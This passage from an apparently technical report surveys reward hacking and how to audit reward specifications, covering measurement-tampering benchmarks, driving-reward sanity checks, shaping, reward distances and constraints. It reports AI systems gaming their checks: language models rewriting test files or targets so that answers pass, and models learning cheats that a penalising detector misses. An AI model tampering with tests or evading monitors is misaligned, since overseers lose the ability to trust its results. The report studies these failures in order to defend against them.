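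In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) study the case where all the sensors agree but are wrong. Their benchmark has four sets of text examples, each example paired with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In one set, each example is a short program with a vault that initially holds a diamond. A "robber" and a "protector" make changes, and the program then measures the shine and hardness of what is in the vault and prints its contents. In one example, all three measurements indicate a diamond even though the robber has removed it, because the robber left an equally hard rock and the protector rewrote the code that reports the shine and the contents. In the terms used here, the rock deceives one sensor and the rewritten code alters the other two, so "measurement tampering" in this benchmark includes both.

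A detector gets a *trusted* set of simple examples, in which the measurements are known to be right, and a larger *untrusted* set, in which some measurements are wrong but not labeled as wrong. For the vault, the trusted set has 5,000 programs and the untrusted set has 20,000. In the untrusted set, 10,000 programs have all positive measurements, but only 8,000 of those have a real diamond. The detector has to score these 8,000 higher than the other 2,000.

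This resembles the position of an engineer who has old records from a hand-written controller, whose behaviour people understood, and new records from a learned one. The extra information in the trusted set only partly overcomes the limit of Moya and colleagues. It can rule out detectors that misidentify diamonds in simple programs, but nothing in the data guarantees that a detector that is right on simple programs will also be right on complicated ones. For example, a detector that has learned to check only whether all the measurements are positive would be useless on the rest of the data, despite classifying the trusted set perfectly.

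Another set consists of stories in which an AI system has a profit target and an auditor checks whether it was met, using the bank's website, the telephone and the transactions. In some of them the system earns the money by hacking or forgery. This isn't tampering, because the profit is real, but a detector that only looks for suspicious activity would flag it. Roger and colleagues found techniques that beat simple baselines on most of the sets, but none performed as well as is possible with the true labels.

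Moya and colleagues survey later detectors for language models, which use other evidence. Some inspect the model's written reasoning or measure how much reasoning it needs before it passes the checker. Another method groups answers by the parameter changes they would cause, and a person inspects a few from each group. Grouping episodes by their recorded readings and spot-checking a few from each group might also work for physical controllers, because a rare exploit with unusual readings would fall into a separate group and be inspected. Exploits with ordinary readings would still be hidden among episodes without exploits.

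### Training against the detector

Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a detector raises the alarm can push the controller toward exploits the detector misses. Suppose the intended behaviour earns 0.6 and two different exploits each earn 1. The detector recognises only one of them, and the penalty lowers that exploit's reward to 0. The other exploit is then the best choice, and the detector raises no alarm when the controller uses it.

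*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that training removes the violations someone notices, while the unnoticed ones keep earning reward. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), language models could cheat in ways that a detector recognised and in ways that it missed. Penalising the recognised cheating led to a high rate of the unrecognised kind. The avatar that learned to move its blocks a little at a time evaded its tampering detector in much the same way.

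In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used an overseer that both blocked and penalised bad actions. For four and a half hours, a person watched a controller learn an Atari game and blocked its dangerous actions. A neural network, the Blocker, learned to imitate those decisions and then took over for the rest of training. In Pong and Space Invaders, where the forbidden actions were simple, the Blocker stopped all of them. The Pong Blocker still worked on a controller that had earlier been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

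Road Runner was harder because the Blocker had to stop the character from dying on the first level, which could happen in many ways. It reduced deaths from about 5,000 per million frames to 100, but the controller found situations in which the Blocker failed to detect the danger. The Blocker was trained on what the controller did in its first few hours. As the controller improved, it reached situations that the person had never judged. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further rounds of oversight, which would make the training data more relevant but take more human time.

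In tests with penalties but no blocking, the controllers never completely stopped taking the forbidden actions. In Pong, this was because a controller that avoids a danger stops getting reminders of it and gradually forgets how bad it is. So even a perfect detector may have to stay on after the behaviour seems to have stopped.

In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), language models had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. The models could edit both the file containing the problem and the file containing the test, so instead of solving the problem they could change the target to something easier or rewrite the test so that it always passed. One model first learned from about 15,600 worked examples, of which 1.2 per cent cheated. After reinforcement learning, it cheated in 96 per cent of its answers.

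They then changed the reward to 1 for passing honestly, $1 - p$ for passing by cheating, and 0 for failing, with the penalty $p$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Cheating fell below 20 per cent and true performance kept improving. Instructions not to touch the tests also suppressed cheating, but true performance dropped to zero with the strict wording and to around 40 per cent with the milder one.

The penalty suppressed cheating even though a cheat still earned more reward than an honest failure. If a cheat always passes, an honest attempt is better only when its chance of success exceeds $1 - p$, where $p$ is the penalty. That threshold is 75 per cent with the smallest penalty and 25 per cent with the largest, which fits the finding that larger penalties suppressed cheating more.

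The apparent contradiction with the result on two kinds of cheating probably comes from the information available to the detector. The penalty formula in *Countdown-Code* uses the true reward of every answer that passes, so the detector made no mistakes and left the model no other exploit to move to. Khalifa and colleagues argue that their setting doesn't require such full access, because every cheat involves a forbidden edit to a file, which a simple comparison of the files would reveal. A similar comparison could protect the log in the two-room building, but it would not detect the controller leaving room B cold, because doing so changes no file.

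When detectors miss some exploits, it helps to keep at least one detector out of training. *hacktrace* (2026) trained a language model that wrote code, penalising it with a detector that looked at the words in its files. The model learned to cheat in ways the detector no longer caught, partly by leaving out comments. Detectors that were not used in training still caught most of these cheats.

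## Auditing a reward specification before training

Spot checks and detectors examine a trained controller, so they catch a fault only after the controller may have learned to exploit it. Some faults can be found earlier, because a reward is a formula and an engineer can calculate on paper the reward for a given sequence of events. A *specification audit* reviews the reward function, its sensors and its time step, before training or independently of it. For the building with one thermometer, an audit would find the fault in about a minute, because the formula includes the price of heating room B but not B's temperature.

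### Eight sanity checks for driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues wrote eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They examined ten of the papers closely and wrote to the researchers for details missing from the papers. A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, but failing any of the last four is only a warning.

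The auditor first checks for *unsafe shaping* by asking whether each reward term measures an outcome that somebody wants or a behaviour that usually leads to one. Passengers want to arrive unhurt, but hardly anyone wants a car to be in the centre of its lane for its own sake. A term that measures such a behaviour is shaping, and the designers then need either a method with a proof of safety or a persuasive argument that the term is safe.

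Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping, and two more arguably did. Some rewards penalised changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead or having the turn signal on, and one rewarded overtaking. Each of these can discourage good driving in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely used shaping. None of the eight stated which terms were shaping and which were the real objective, or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

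Classifying a reward term takes some judgement. One of the two borderline papers rewarded keeping to the right, which is the law in some American states and only a habit in others.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a designer can add guidance to any reward without changing which policies are best, as long as the guidance has a particular form. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi$, a number for each state that is higher where the controller seems closer to success. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra

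$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give the reason. In the discounted sum of these extras over an episode, the potential of every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

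The controller can't influence its starting state, and $\gamma^T$ shrinks towards zero as an episode gets longer, so the shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount. For any other kind of added reward, there is some plant and some original reward for which none of the original best policies is still best after the addition.

If the potential had been the negative of the distance to the goal, the simulated bicycle that rode in circles would have lost as much reward riding away from the goal on each lap as it gained riding toward it.

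In short episodes, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ doesn't vanish, so the designer needs a precaution, such as setting the potential to zero in every state where an episode ends, whether through success, a crash or the time limit.

The cancellation doesn't require an accurate potential. Suppose a robot estimates its progress from its wheel counters, and the designer uses that estimate as the potential. Spinning the wheels on the spot raises the estimate and earns extra reward for a while, but the robot loses all of it when the potential returns to zero at the end. Designers can therefore use an unreliable sensor for shaping without changing which policy is best, though a bad estimate may slow learning. Shaping also preserves any fault in the original reward. In the two-room building, for example, the best policy still wouldn't use electricity to heat room B, whatever potential the designer chose.

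### Crashing, staying parked or arriving

The second check compares the reward with people's preferences. The auditor picks two sequences of events that nearly everyone would rank the same way, then adds up the reward for each. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car.

The calculation was possible for nine of the ten rewards; in the tenth task, a collision seems to be impossible. The table gives the estimated returns, with a third column for a drive that arrives safely.

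| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving among pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| CARLA simulator, reward for distance | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CARLA simulator, reward for speed | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| CARLA simulator, reward for matching a target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
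| CARLA simulator, reward for planned manoeuvres | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| Highway with overtaking | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

Only the first two rewards give a parked car a higher return than a crash. (For the first crash, Knox and colleagues report −515.71, which leaves out the effect of the car's speed. The table uses the value consistent with the rest of their calculation.) The racing game is a special case because nobody gets hurt in it.

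The reward for distance in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each kilometre per hour gained. It subtracted 2 points if the car ended up entirely in the opposite lane, and 0.00002 if the damage was total. A car that drove 500 metres, reached 60 km/h, swerved fully into the opposite lane and was wrecked would have earned about $500 + 3 - 2 = 501$. The penalty for total damage equalled the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress.

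Under such a reward, staying parked is never the better choice, even when driving is certain to end in a crash. Training on it doesn't necessarily produce a car that crashes on purpose, because a crash ends the episode and the car loses the reward it would have earned on the rest of the trip.

These returns depend on guesses about distances and speeds. Knox and colleagues list their guesses so that readers can try other values. If the route were 10 metres long instead of a kilometre, the same CARLA crash would earn $5 + 3 - 2 = 6$, which is still better than staying parked.

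### How many crashes a reward tolerates

A reward can put all three outcomes in the right order and still accept far too much risk. The third check finds the chance of success at which driving and staying parked earn the same return on average. If $p$ is that chance and $G$ stands for the return of each outcome, then

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

One example is the reward for crossing an intersection that Isele and colleagues published in 2018. It subtracts 0.01 at every 0.2-second step, subtracts 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed a route of about 20 metres and a crossing time of 4 seconds, with a time limit of 20 seconds.

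- A crash halfway comes after 10 steps and earns $-0.1 - 10 = -10.1$.
- Staying parked for 100 steps earns $-1$.
- Arriving takes 20 steps and earns $-0.2 + 1 = 0.8$.

The equation gives $p = 9.1/10.9$, or about 0.835, which is about 5.06 successful crossings per crash. Counting half a route for the crash, the car covers $(5.06 + 0.5) \times 0.02$ km, or about 110 metres, per collision. A car that crashes slightly less often than this earns more on average than one that stays parked.

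The other reward that passed the second check allows about one crash per kilometre, which Knox and colleagues estimate is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. All nine rewards allow a crash rate at least as high as that of those drivers.

The collision penalty in the intersection reward would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to meet the drunk teenager's standard of roughly one crash per 2,000 km. One objection is that an untrained policy would learn never to move under such a penalty. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. They suggest choosing the true value by expressing every outcome in money. For instance, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at \$11.6 million in 2020.

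The check also shows the effect of settings that don't look like part of the reward, such as the time limit. Isele and colleagues used a 60-second limit at intersections with a blocked view. Under that limit, staying parked earns −3, and by the same calculation, a car that crashes every 47 metres scores no worse than one that stays parked.

Shaping has a similar effect if the designers don't set the potential to zero at the end of every episode. Suppose there is no discounting and the potential rises from −1 at the start to −0.5 halfway and 0 on the far side. Setting it to zero at every ending adds 1 to all three returns and leaves the tolerated crash rate unchanged. Otherwise, shaping adds 0.5 to the return for crashing, 1 for arriving and 0 for staying parked, so the tolerated crash rate becomes one every 71 metres.

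### Loopholes, missing outcomes and double counting

The fourth check is for loopholes that a controller could learn to exploit. When a trained controller does something undesirable, the auditor estimates the return for that episode with and without the behaviour. If the episode earns more with the behaviour, the reward probably has a loophole. Finding such behaviour usually requires training a controller first, but an auditor can also invent the behaviour and score it on paper.

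Knox and colleagues found no disastrous loophole in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already removed the worst ones. They found a mild one in the racing game. Its designers reported that their cars didn't take the best line through bends, partly because the reward encouraged them to stay in the middle of the track.

The fifth check is for missing terms. The auditor lists the outcomes that matter to anyone affected and looks for each in the formula. For a car, the list might include progress, travel time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside. A reward without a term for the passengers' experience does nothing to discourage jerky driving. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, cite nine driving papers with no term for comfort. They also criticise the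 common practice of giving every collision the same penalty, which penalises a low-speed scrape as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at high speed.

A reward specification can include a relevant quantity but measure it in the wrong form. One natural measure of progress is the fraction of the route the car has completed. A taxi service that always stops halfway then scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second service, as would most people.

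The sixth check finds outcomes that the reward counts twice. If a reward penalises both collisions and repair bills, it penalises collision damage to the car twice. Deleting either term would leave other harms unpenalised, because collisions also hurt people and ordinary wear also leads to repairs. The designers can instead limit the collision penalty to harm to people and damage to other property, and let the repair bill cover damage to the car.

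### Trial and error

The seventh check concerns how the designers arrived at the reward. In *trial-and-error design*, they write a reward, train a controller on it, adjust the reward based on the controller's behavior, and repeat. Eight of the research groups that Knox and colleagues contacted described their design process, and all eight had worked this way.

A reward that designers adjust through repeated test runs may suit only the algorithm and length of training used in those runs. Designers typically test each version briefly, then train the final controller for longer. A loophole that takes a million training steps to find will not appear in tests of a hundred thousand. Comparisons between algorithms also become unfair, because the reward favours the one the designers used while adjusting it.

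In a 2023 study of reward design, Booth, Knox and colleagues used computer experiments to confirm that a reward can fit one learning algorithm and its settings too closely. They then watched experts design rewards and found the same problem. The experts also tended to judge how good each action was in each state separately, whereas a learning algorithm maximises the total reward. That habit can produce a reward in which every term looks sensible but the behaviour with the highest total is one nobody wants. For example, a small bonus for being near the goal can make waiting there more rewarding than arriving.

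Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two situations. Designers can use it to tune shaping that they keep separate from the true reward, because shaping is part of the solution, not the task. They can also change the true reward when a controller's behaviour reveals something about what they want.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now carry out the same loop. In Eureka, a system from 2023, a language model writes reward functions as code. The system trains controllers on them and reports the results to the model, which writes an improved set. The system uses a separate task score, supplied by people, to choose which rewards to keep.

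That task score is therefore the main check on the result, but it can also miss errors. If it counts a brick as lifted whenever the brick's bottom face is high enough, the search will keep rewards that train the arm to flip the brick instead of lifting it. Trying many candidates makes this more likely, for the same reason that a thermometer in room B becomes less informative when engineers use it to choose among a hundred controllers.

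Another system, REvolve, uses human feedback to guide the search. This helps when people can see the fault, but not when it is hidden from the camera, as with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object. *RHyVE* (2026) treats rewards written by language models as hypotheses to be verified, and accounts for how competent the controller already is.

Reward code written by a language model is readable, so the checks for driving rewards apply to it unchanged. People are unlikely to read dozens of candidates in every round, but a program can use each one to score a few stored drives and reject any that gives a crash a higher score than staying parked. This takes very little computation compared with training a controller on each candidate.

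### Writing the specification down

The eighth check is whether the description of the learning problem is complete. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely gave the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. For another paper, even the first author didn't know how many simulated seconds a step lasted. Without the step length, a reader can't tell how far ahead the controller looks or how a penalty per step compares with a penalty per crash.

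*Reward Reports*, a form of documentation that Thomas Gilbert and colleagues proposed in 2022, extend this to systems in use. Designers record what the system optimises, why they chose it and what effects they expect, then update the report as the system or its surroundings change. This is useful because a reward can become wrong without anyone editing it. For example, a new heater in room B changes which behaviour the old formula rewards. But a report doesn't test anything by itself, and a designer who never thought about room B would leave it out.

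### A table for auditing sensors

None of the eight checks covers how the sensors work. An engineer can check this with a table that has a column for each term in the reward. The example table, made for this report, covers an imaginary cart that carries glass vials along a 40-metre corridor and uses a lift to set the tray on a shelf. The cart earns 1 point per metre driven and 50 for a delivery. It loses 10 points each time its bumper closes and a few points for shaking the tray. An episode lasts up to 120 seconds.

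| | Distance | Collisions | Shaking | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Wheel counter | Switch behind the front bumper | Accelerometer under the tray | Scale in the shelf |
| Coverage | Turns of the wheels only | Front only | Up-and-down motion only | Total weight, whatever its source |
| Range | Up to 2 m/s | On or off | Up to twice gravity | 0 to 20 kg |
| Resolution | 1 mm | Any push over 5 newtons | A hundredth of gravity | 50 g |
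| Readings per second | 100 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Delay | 10 ms | 50 ms | 100 ms | 2 s |
| Reading when it fails | Zero | No contact | Last value | Last value |
| Cheapest way to satisfy it without doing the task | Spin the wheels against a wall | Drive backwards | Shake the tray exactly ten times a second | Press on the shelf with the lift |

The last row supplies behaviours to compare with a genuine delivery. Suppose a genuine delivery loses 5 points for shaking and earns $40 + 50 - 5 = 85$. A cart that presses against a wall and spins its wheels at 1 metre per second earns 120 points for distance and loses 10 only once, because the bumper stays closed. Its total is 110, which is 25 more than the delivery earns.

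A cart that drives to the shelf and presses on it without unloading the tray also earns 85. This is a blind spot in the strict sense, because the measured reward is the same even though the vials never arrive. Adding even a small penalty for unloading time would make the false delivery earn more reward than the real one.

One repair is to convert the distance reward to potential-based shaping, which would reduce the honest total to 45 and the total at the wall to −10. Another is to add a second scale, on the cart, which could confirm that the tray had left it. The resolution row shows that the shelf's scale may still miss two lost vials if each weighs 20 grams.

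The row for failures is the easiest to overlook. A broken wheel counter lowers the cart's score, so someone will probably investigate, but a broken bumper wire stops the cart from losing points for collisions, so its score can rise. The row also shows what the cart could gain by damaging an instrument, since a cart that could pull out its own bumper wire would have a reason to do so. Engineers can prevent both problems by using a normally closed switch that opens on contact, so that a broken wire looks like a collision.

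### Searching for bad trajectories

The last row of the table depends on somebody's imagination, and a computer can help by searching a simulator. The target comes from the definition of a hackable pair in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, in which the measured and true rewards rank two policies in opposite orders. Writing $\tau$ for a trajectory, the program looks for

$$\max_\tau \; \big[\,G_{\text{measured}}(\tau) - \lambda\, G_{\text{true}}(\tau)\,\big],$$

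where $\lambda$ sets how strongly it favours trajectories with a low true value. If only deliveries count towards the true objective, spinning against the wall would be a strong candidate, with a measured return of 110 and a true return of 0.

The search needs a true objective that a program can calculate. Where none exists, a person can judge the trajectories. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes a method that generates trajectories for a person to label, including ones that could not happen in the training environment. In a navigation task, these could include a trap that the controller would not encounter in training. The method performed better than one that used only trajectories from the training environment.

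*Inverse reward design* helps auditors decide where to search. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, the method treats a written reward as evidence about what the designers want. It assumes only that the reward they chose leads to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind, and infers a range of possible true rewards from that. For instance, if the two-room building's engineer had tested the formula only in summer, good results wouldn't show whether the engineer cared about room B, so the audit should include a winter day.

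A search in a simulator also misses whatever the simulator leaves out. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) addresses a version of this problem for robots whose reward model scores imagined videos of what a planned movement would do. It trains a second model, a risk auditor, on the differences between those scores and the results of matching executions, so that the auditor can estimate when the reward model is likely to score a movement too highly. The auditor cannot learn this without the execution results.

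### Distances between reward functions

Another automated approach measures how far apart two reward functions are. Subtracting one from the other isn't enough, because doubling a reward or adding potential-based shaping changes its values but not its best policies. Gleave and colleagues designed the *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison*, or EPIC, to ignore such changes. It first converts each reward to a standard form,

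$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are states and actions drawn independently at random. Any shaping cancels out of this expression. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions, the *coverage distribution*, and the distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

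Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, and opposite ones a distance of 1.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much true return a controller can lose by being optimal for the wrong reward. The loss is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D,$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the true reward, and $K$ is how many times more often the best controllers may make a transition than the sample includes it. Suppose the true reward is always 1 or −1 and $\gamma = 0.99$. A distance of 0.01 then limits the loss to 16 points when $K = 1$. When $K = 20$, the limit is 320, which is useless because no two returns can differ by more than 200.

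The sample therefore has to include a trained controller's behavior, which nobody knows before training. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated the danger in a small maze with a reward called Mirage, which matched the true reward almost everywhere but gave more for reaching a false goal behind a wall. The table compares Mirage with a reward learned from correct examples.

| | Learned reward | Mirage |
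|---|---|---|
| Distance, sampling random behaviour | 0.036 | 0.017 |
| Distance, sampling an expert's behaviour | 0.034 | 0.00005 |
| Distance, sampling a mixture of both | 0.026 | 0.397 |
| True return after training | −5.5 | −30.4 |

Training on the true reward gave −5.2. Random movement rarely reached the false goal and the expert had no reason to go there, so Mirage looked like the better reward on either sample alone. An audit of the two-room building could fail in the same way. If the sample came from old records in which room B was always at 20.8 °C, the measured and true rewards would differ by a constant, so the distance between them would be zero.

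EPIC can be computed without knowing how the plant behaves, but its successors require that knowledge. The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), for example, uses the probabilities of the plant's next states. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) propose a family of distances that also ignores reward differences that average out. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, these distances treat a reward of 1 for each state the same as a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other.

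They also criticise EPIC's guarantee for depending on the size of the rewards rather than on the gap between the best and worst returns a controller can achieve. If the controller has little influence over most of the reward, a small EPIC distance may still allow a policy that is about as bad as possible. The STARC distances don't have this problem, because they are small exactly when the largest possible loss is small relative to that gap.

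Skalse and colleagues compared reward distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random plants. The distances' correlation with the true return a controller would lose was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. In a larger task with a simulated robot arm, their method ranked four rewards in the expected order but gave poor absolute values. It estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards instead of 0, perhaps because sampling errors add up instead of cancelling. An auditor could use these distances to rank candidate rewards, but they are not enough to establish that a reward is safe.

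All these distances require the true reward as a function, which an auditor usually lacks. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) could use EPIC to assess a reward computed from images because its tasks had known goal states. Gleave and colleagues suggest that, without a true reward, engineers could compare several learned rewards and put more trust in a large group that agrees. Agreement means little if all the rewards use the same sensor. Rewards based on the thermometer in room A, for example, would agree about room B even though none of them measures it.

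A person's ranking can take the place of the true reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) introduces the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which measures how closely a reward's ranking matches a person's. A simple version is the share of pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. For the three drives, the CARLA reward for distance agrees with the person on two pairs and disagrees on one, so it scores 0.33. The intersection reward agrees on all three and scores 1.

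That perfect score doesn't reflect how many crashes the reward allows. The published coefficient can reflect this because it compares mixtures of trajectories as well as single ones. For example, a person could rank staying parked above driving that causes one crash in every 1,000 crossings, while the intersection reward would rank the driving higher.

In a study, 11 practitioners selected rewards that trained good controllers 41 per cent more often when they had access to the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, and 82 per cent of them preferred having it. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) tested it on people who were writing rewards rather than choosing between them. It helped them too, but they still went through 40 versions of their designs.

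Rankings can also guide repairs to the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learn a correction that focuses on the pairs the written reward ranks wrongly and stays close to zero where the reward already agrees with people.

### What checks by hand miss

Abouelazm and colleagues looked for a comprehensive way to validate reward functions for driving and found none. The closest they found was the list of eight checks, which they considered impractical to carry out by hand in such a complex domain. Their main example was the search for loopholes, which would require an auditor to foresee every behaviour the reward might encourage. Few people would have predicted, for instance, that a simulated creature could fly by knocking two of its own corners together.

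The objection is valid for loopholes, but it applies less to some of the other checks. Adding up the rewards for a crash and for a parked car takes about an hour, and seven of nine published rewards failed that check. The sensor table is also manageable, because a robot has a limited number of sensors even if its possible behaviours are unlimited. Any failure identifies a definite fault before anyone has paid for training, though a reward that passes every check may still be unsafe.

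Abouelazm and colleagues suggested basing an automatic framework on programs that generate dangerous traffic scenarios. These programs currently search for situations in which a controller fails. No complete framework of this kind for physical controllers seems to have appeared since 2024, though several parts of one have.

The closest thing to a full procedure comes from work on language models. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) validates a reward made up of another model's answers to yes-or-no safety questions. The researchers fix the questions before training and test the answers on human-labelled examples. They then train a model on the reward and measure whether the rate of an undesirable behaviour falls. The reward passes only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the change lies below zero. They also use a second judge, because a judge that resembles the model supplying the reward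 may share its blind spot.

Engineers could do something similar with a robot by training it in simulation on the candidate reward and scoring it with measurements the reward doesn't use. The result would hold only for the network size and training length they tried.

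## Reward designs that leave less to exploit

Suppose an audit finds the fault in the two-room building, and the engineer puts a thermometer in room B. The engineer must now combine two temperatures into one number. There are several ways to do this, each with its own blind spot. More ambitious reward designs also have blind spots, which are often harder to find.

### Two thermometers, one number

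The simplest formula uses the average temperature:

$$\left(\frac{T_A + T_B}{2} - 21\right)^2 + 3.2\,(p_A + p_B)$$

A kilowatt raises the average by 4 °C whichever room it heats, so the cost depends only on the total power. The best total is 3.9 kW, which gives an average of 20.6 °C. An even split puts both rooms at 20.6 °C. Sending all the power to room A holds A at 36.2 °C and B at 5 °C, and the measured cost is the same. If A's heater were slightly more efficient, using that heater alone would give the lowest measured cost.

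Penalising the larger of the two squared errors, instead of the error in the average, removes this solution.

| | Cost using the average | Cost using the larger error | Cost to the occupants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rooms at 20.6 °C | 12.64 | 12.64 | 12.80 |
| A at 36.2 °C, B at 5 °C | 12.64 | 268.48 | 499.52 |
| A at 20.8 °C, B at 5 °C | 71.93 | 262.32 | 262.36 |
| Both rooms at 5 °C | 256 | 256 | 512 |

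The bottom two rows apply when B's heater breaks. Room B then stays at 5 °C whatever the controller does, so the larger error remains 256. Heating A would only add to the electricity bill, so the controller switches A's heater off too.

Adding the two squared errors has neither fault, because the sum is the occupants' own loss. But averaging them instead can make the reward fail. Suppose a building has a hundred such rooms, and an engineer averages the squared errors but still penalizes every kilowatt. Each room's error then has a weight of 0.01. Heating a room raises the reward only if that weight is above 0.0125, so the controller heats none of them.

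Any rule that combines several sensor readings into one number will give some different sets of readings the same number. In an average, errors in opposite directions can cancel, and a maximum ignores all but the highest reading. A median is popular because it ignores a single broken sensor, but it also ignores a real fire that only one sensor detects. The designer has to choose which of these ties to accept, preferably ones that the controller can't produce or that are harmless.

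### Sensors that fail in different ways

Two instruments can also measure the same quantity as a check on each other. The delivery cart that spun its wheels against a wall would have earned nothing for it if the reward had used the lower of two speeds, one from the wheel counter and one from a camera pointed at the floor. A second wheel counter would not have helped, because it would have counted the same spin.

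Multiplying the sensors' error rates gives a reasonable estimate of how often both are wrong by accident. If each sensor is wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently, both are wrong 0.01 per cent of the time. With a learned controller, the true rate can be far higher, because training favours any state where both sensors are wrong in the direction that increases the reward. If the cart drives onto a loose mat, for example, its spinning wheels may drag the mat backwards under the camera, and both sensors then register speed.

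Redundancy also leaves some genuine deliveries unrewarded. If two sensors each independently miss 5 per cent of genuine deliveries and the reward requires both, the cart loses its reward for nearly 10 per cent of them. A median of three sensors tolerates any one wrong reading, by the same majority argument that Everitt and colleagues used for reports on corrupted rewards. This protection fails if all three sensors write to a log that the controller can edit. No robot experiment seems to have measured how much such cross-checking reduces exploitation, so the case for it rests mostly on reasoning about particular instruments.

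### Constraints instead of penalties

A penalty puts a price on bad behaviour, and a controller will pay the price whenever it gets more in return. A *constraint* sets a limit instead. Write $J_R$ for the expected return, $J_C$ for the expected amount of something undesirable, and $b$ for the most of it that the designers will accept. The controller then has to maximise $J_R$ subject to $J_C \le b$. A common method, *Lagrangian* training, solves

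$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - b\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is a penalty weight that the training program adjusts automatically. It rises while the controller exceeds the limit and falls while the controller is below it.

In the building, the engineer could require the controller to keep both rooms at 20 °C or above while using as little electricity as possible. If the engineer instead sets a fixed penalty for each degree below 20, it has to exceed the cost of a degree of heat, which is 0.4. A penalty of 0.5 gets room B heated until the price of electricity doubles. A degree then costs 0.8, and the controller switches the heater off. The constraint still requires 20 °C after the price change, and $\lambda$ adjusts when the controller is retrained.

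Choosing weights gets harder with several requirements. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a navigation task in which the agent had to look at a marker 90 per cent of the time, and every penalty weight tried was good enough. When the agent also had to avoid lava in its way, most combinations of weights made it either break a requirement or navigate poorly. Sometimes no weight works. If a controller earned a fixed amount for each degree in room B, it would leave the heater off when that amount was below 0.4 and run it at full power when it was above, so it would never aim for 20 °C. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints in deep learning generally, proves that fixed penalties can miss a solution in this way whatever the weight. In one of its examples, a Lagrangian method reached 84 per cent accuracy at the required limit, whereas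 the closest penalty weight that met the limit reached 74 per cent.

In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a walking controller for BRUCE, a child-sized humanoid robot, with energy use as a constraint instead of part of the reward. They report that the robot used about 2.3 times less energy than with a controller trained on ordinary reward terms, and about 6 times less than with a conventional planning controller. These results concern efficiency and tuning, and don't measure whether constraints are harder to exploit.

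They can certainly be exploited if they limit an average. Room B averages 20 °C over a day if it spends half the day at 35 °C and half at 5 °C. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), which trained a two-legged robot called Bolt, avoids that particular trick by limiting the probability of a violation:

$$\mathbb{P}\,[\,c(s,a) > 0\,] \le \epsilon$$

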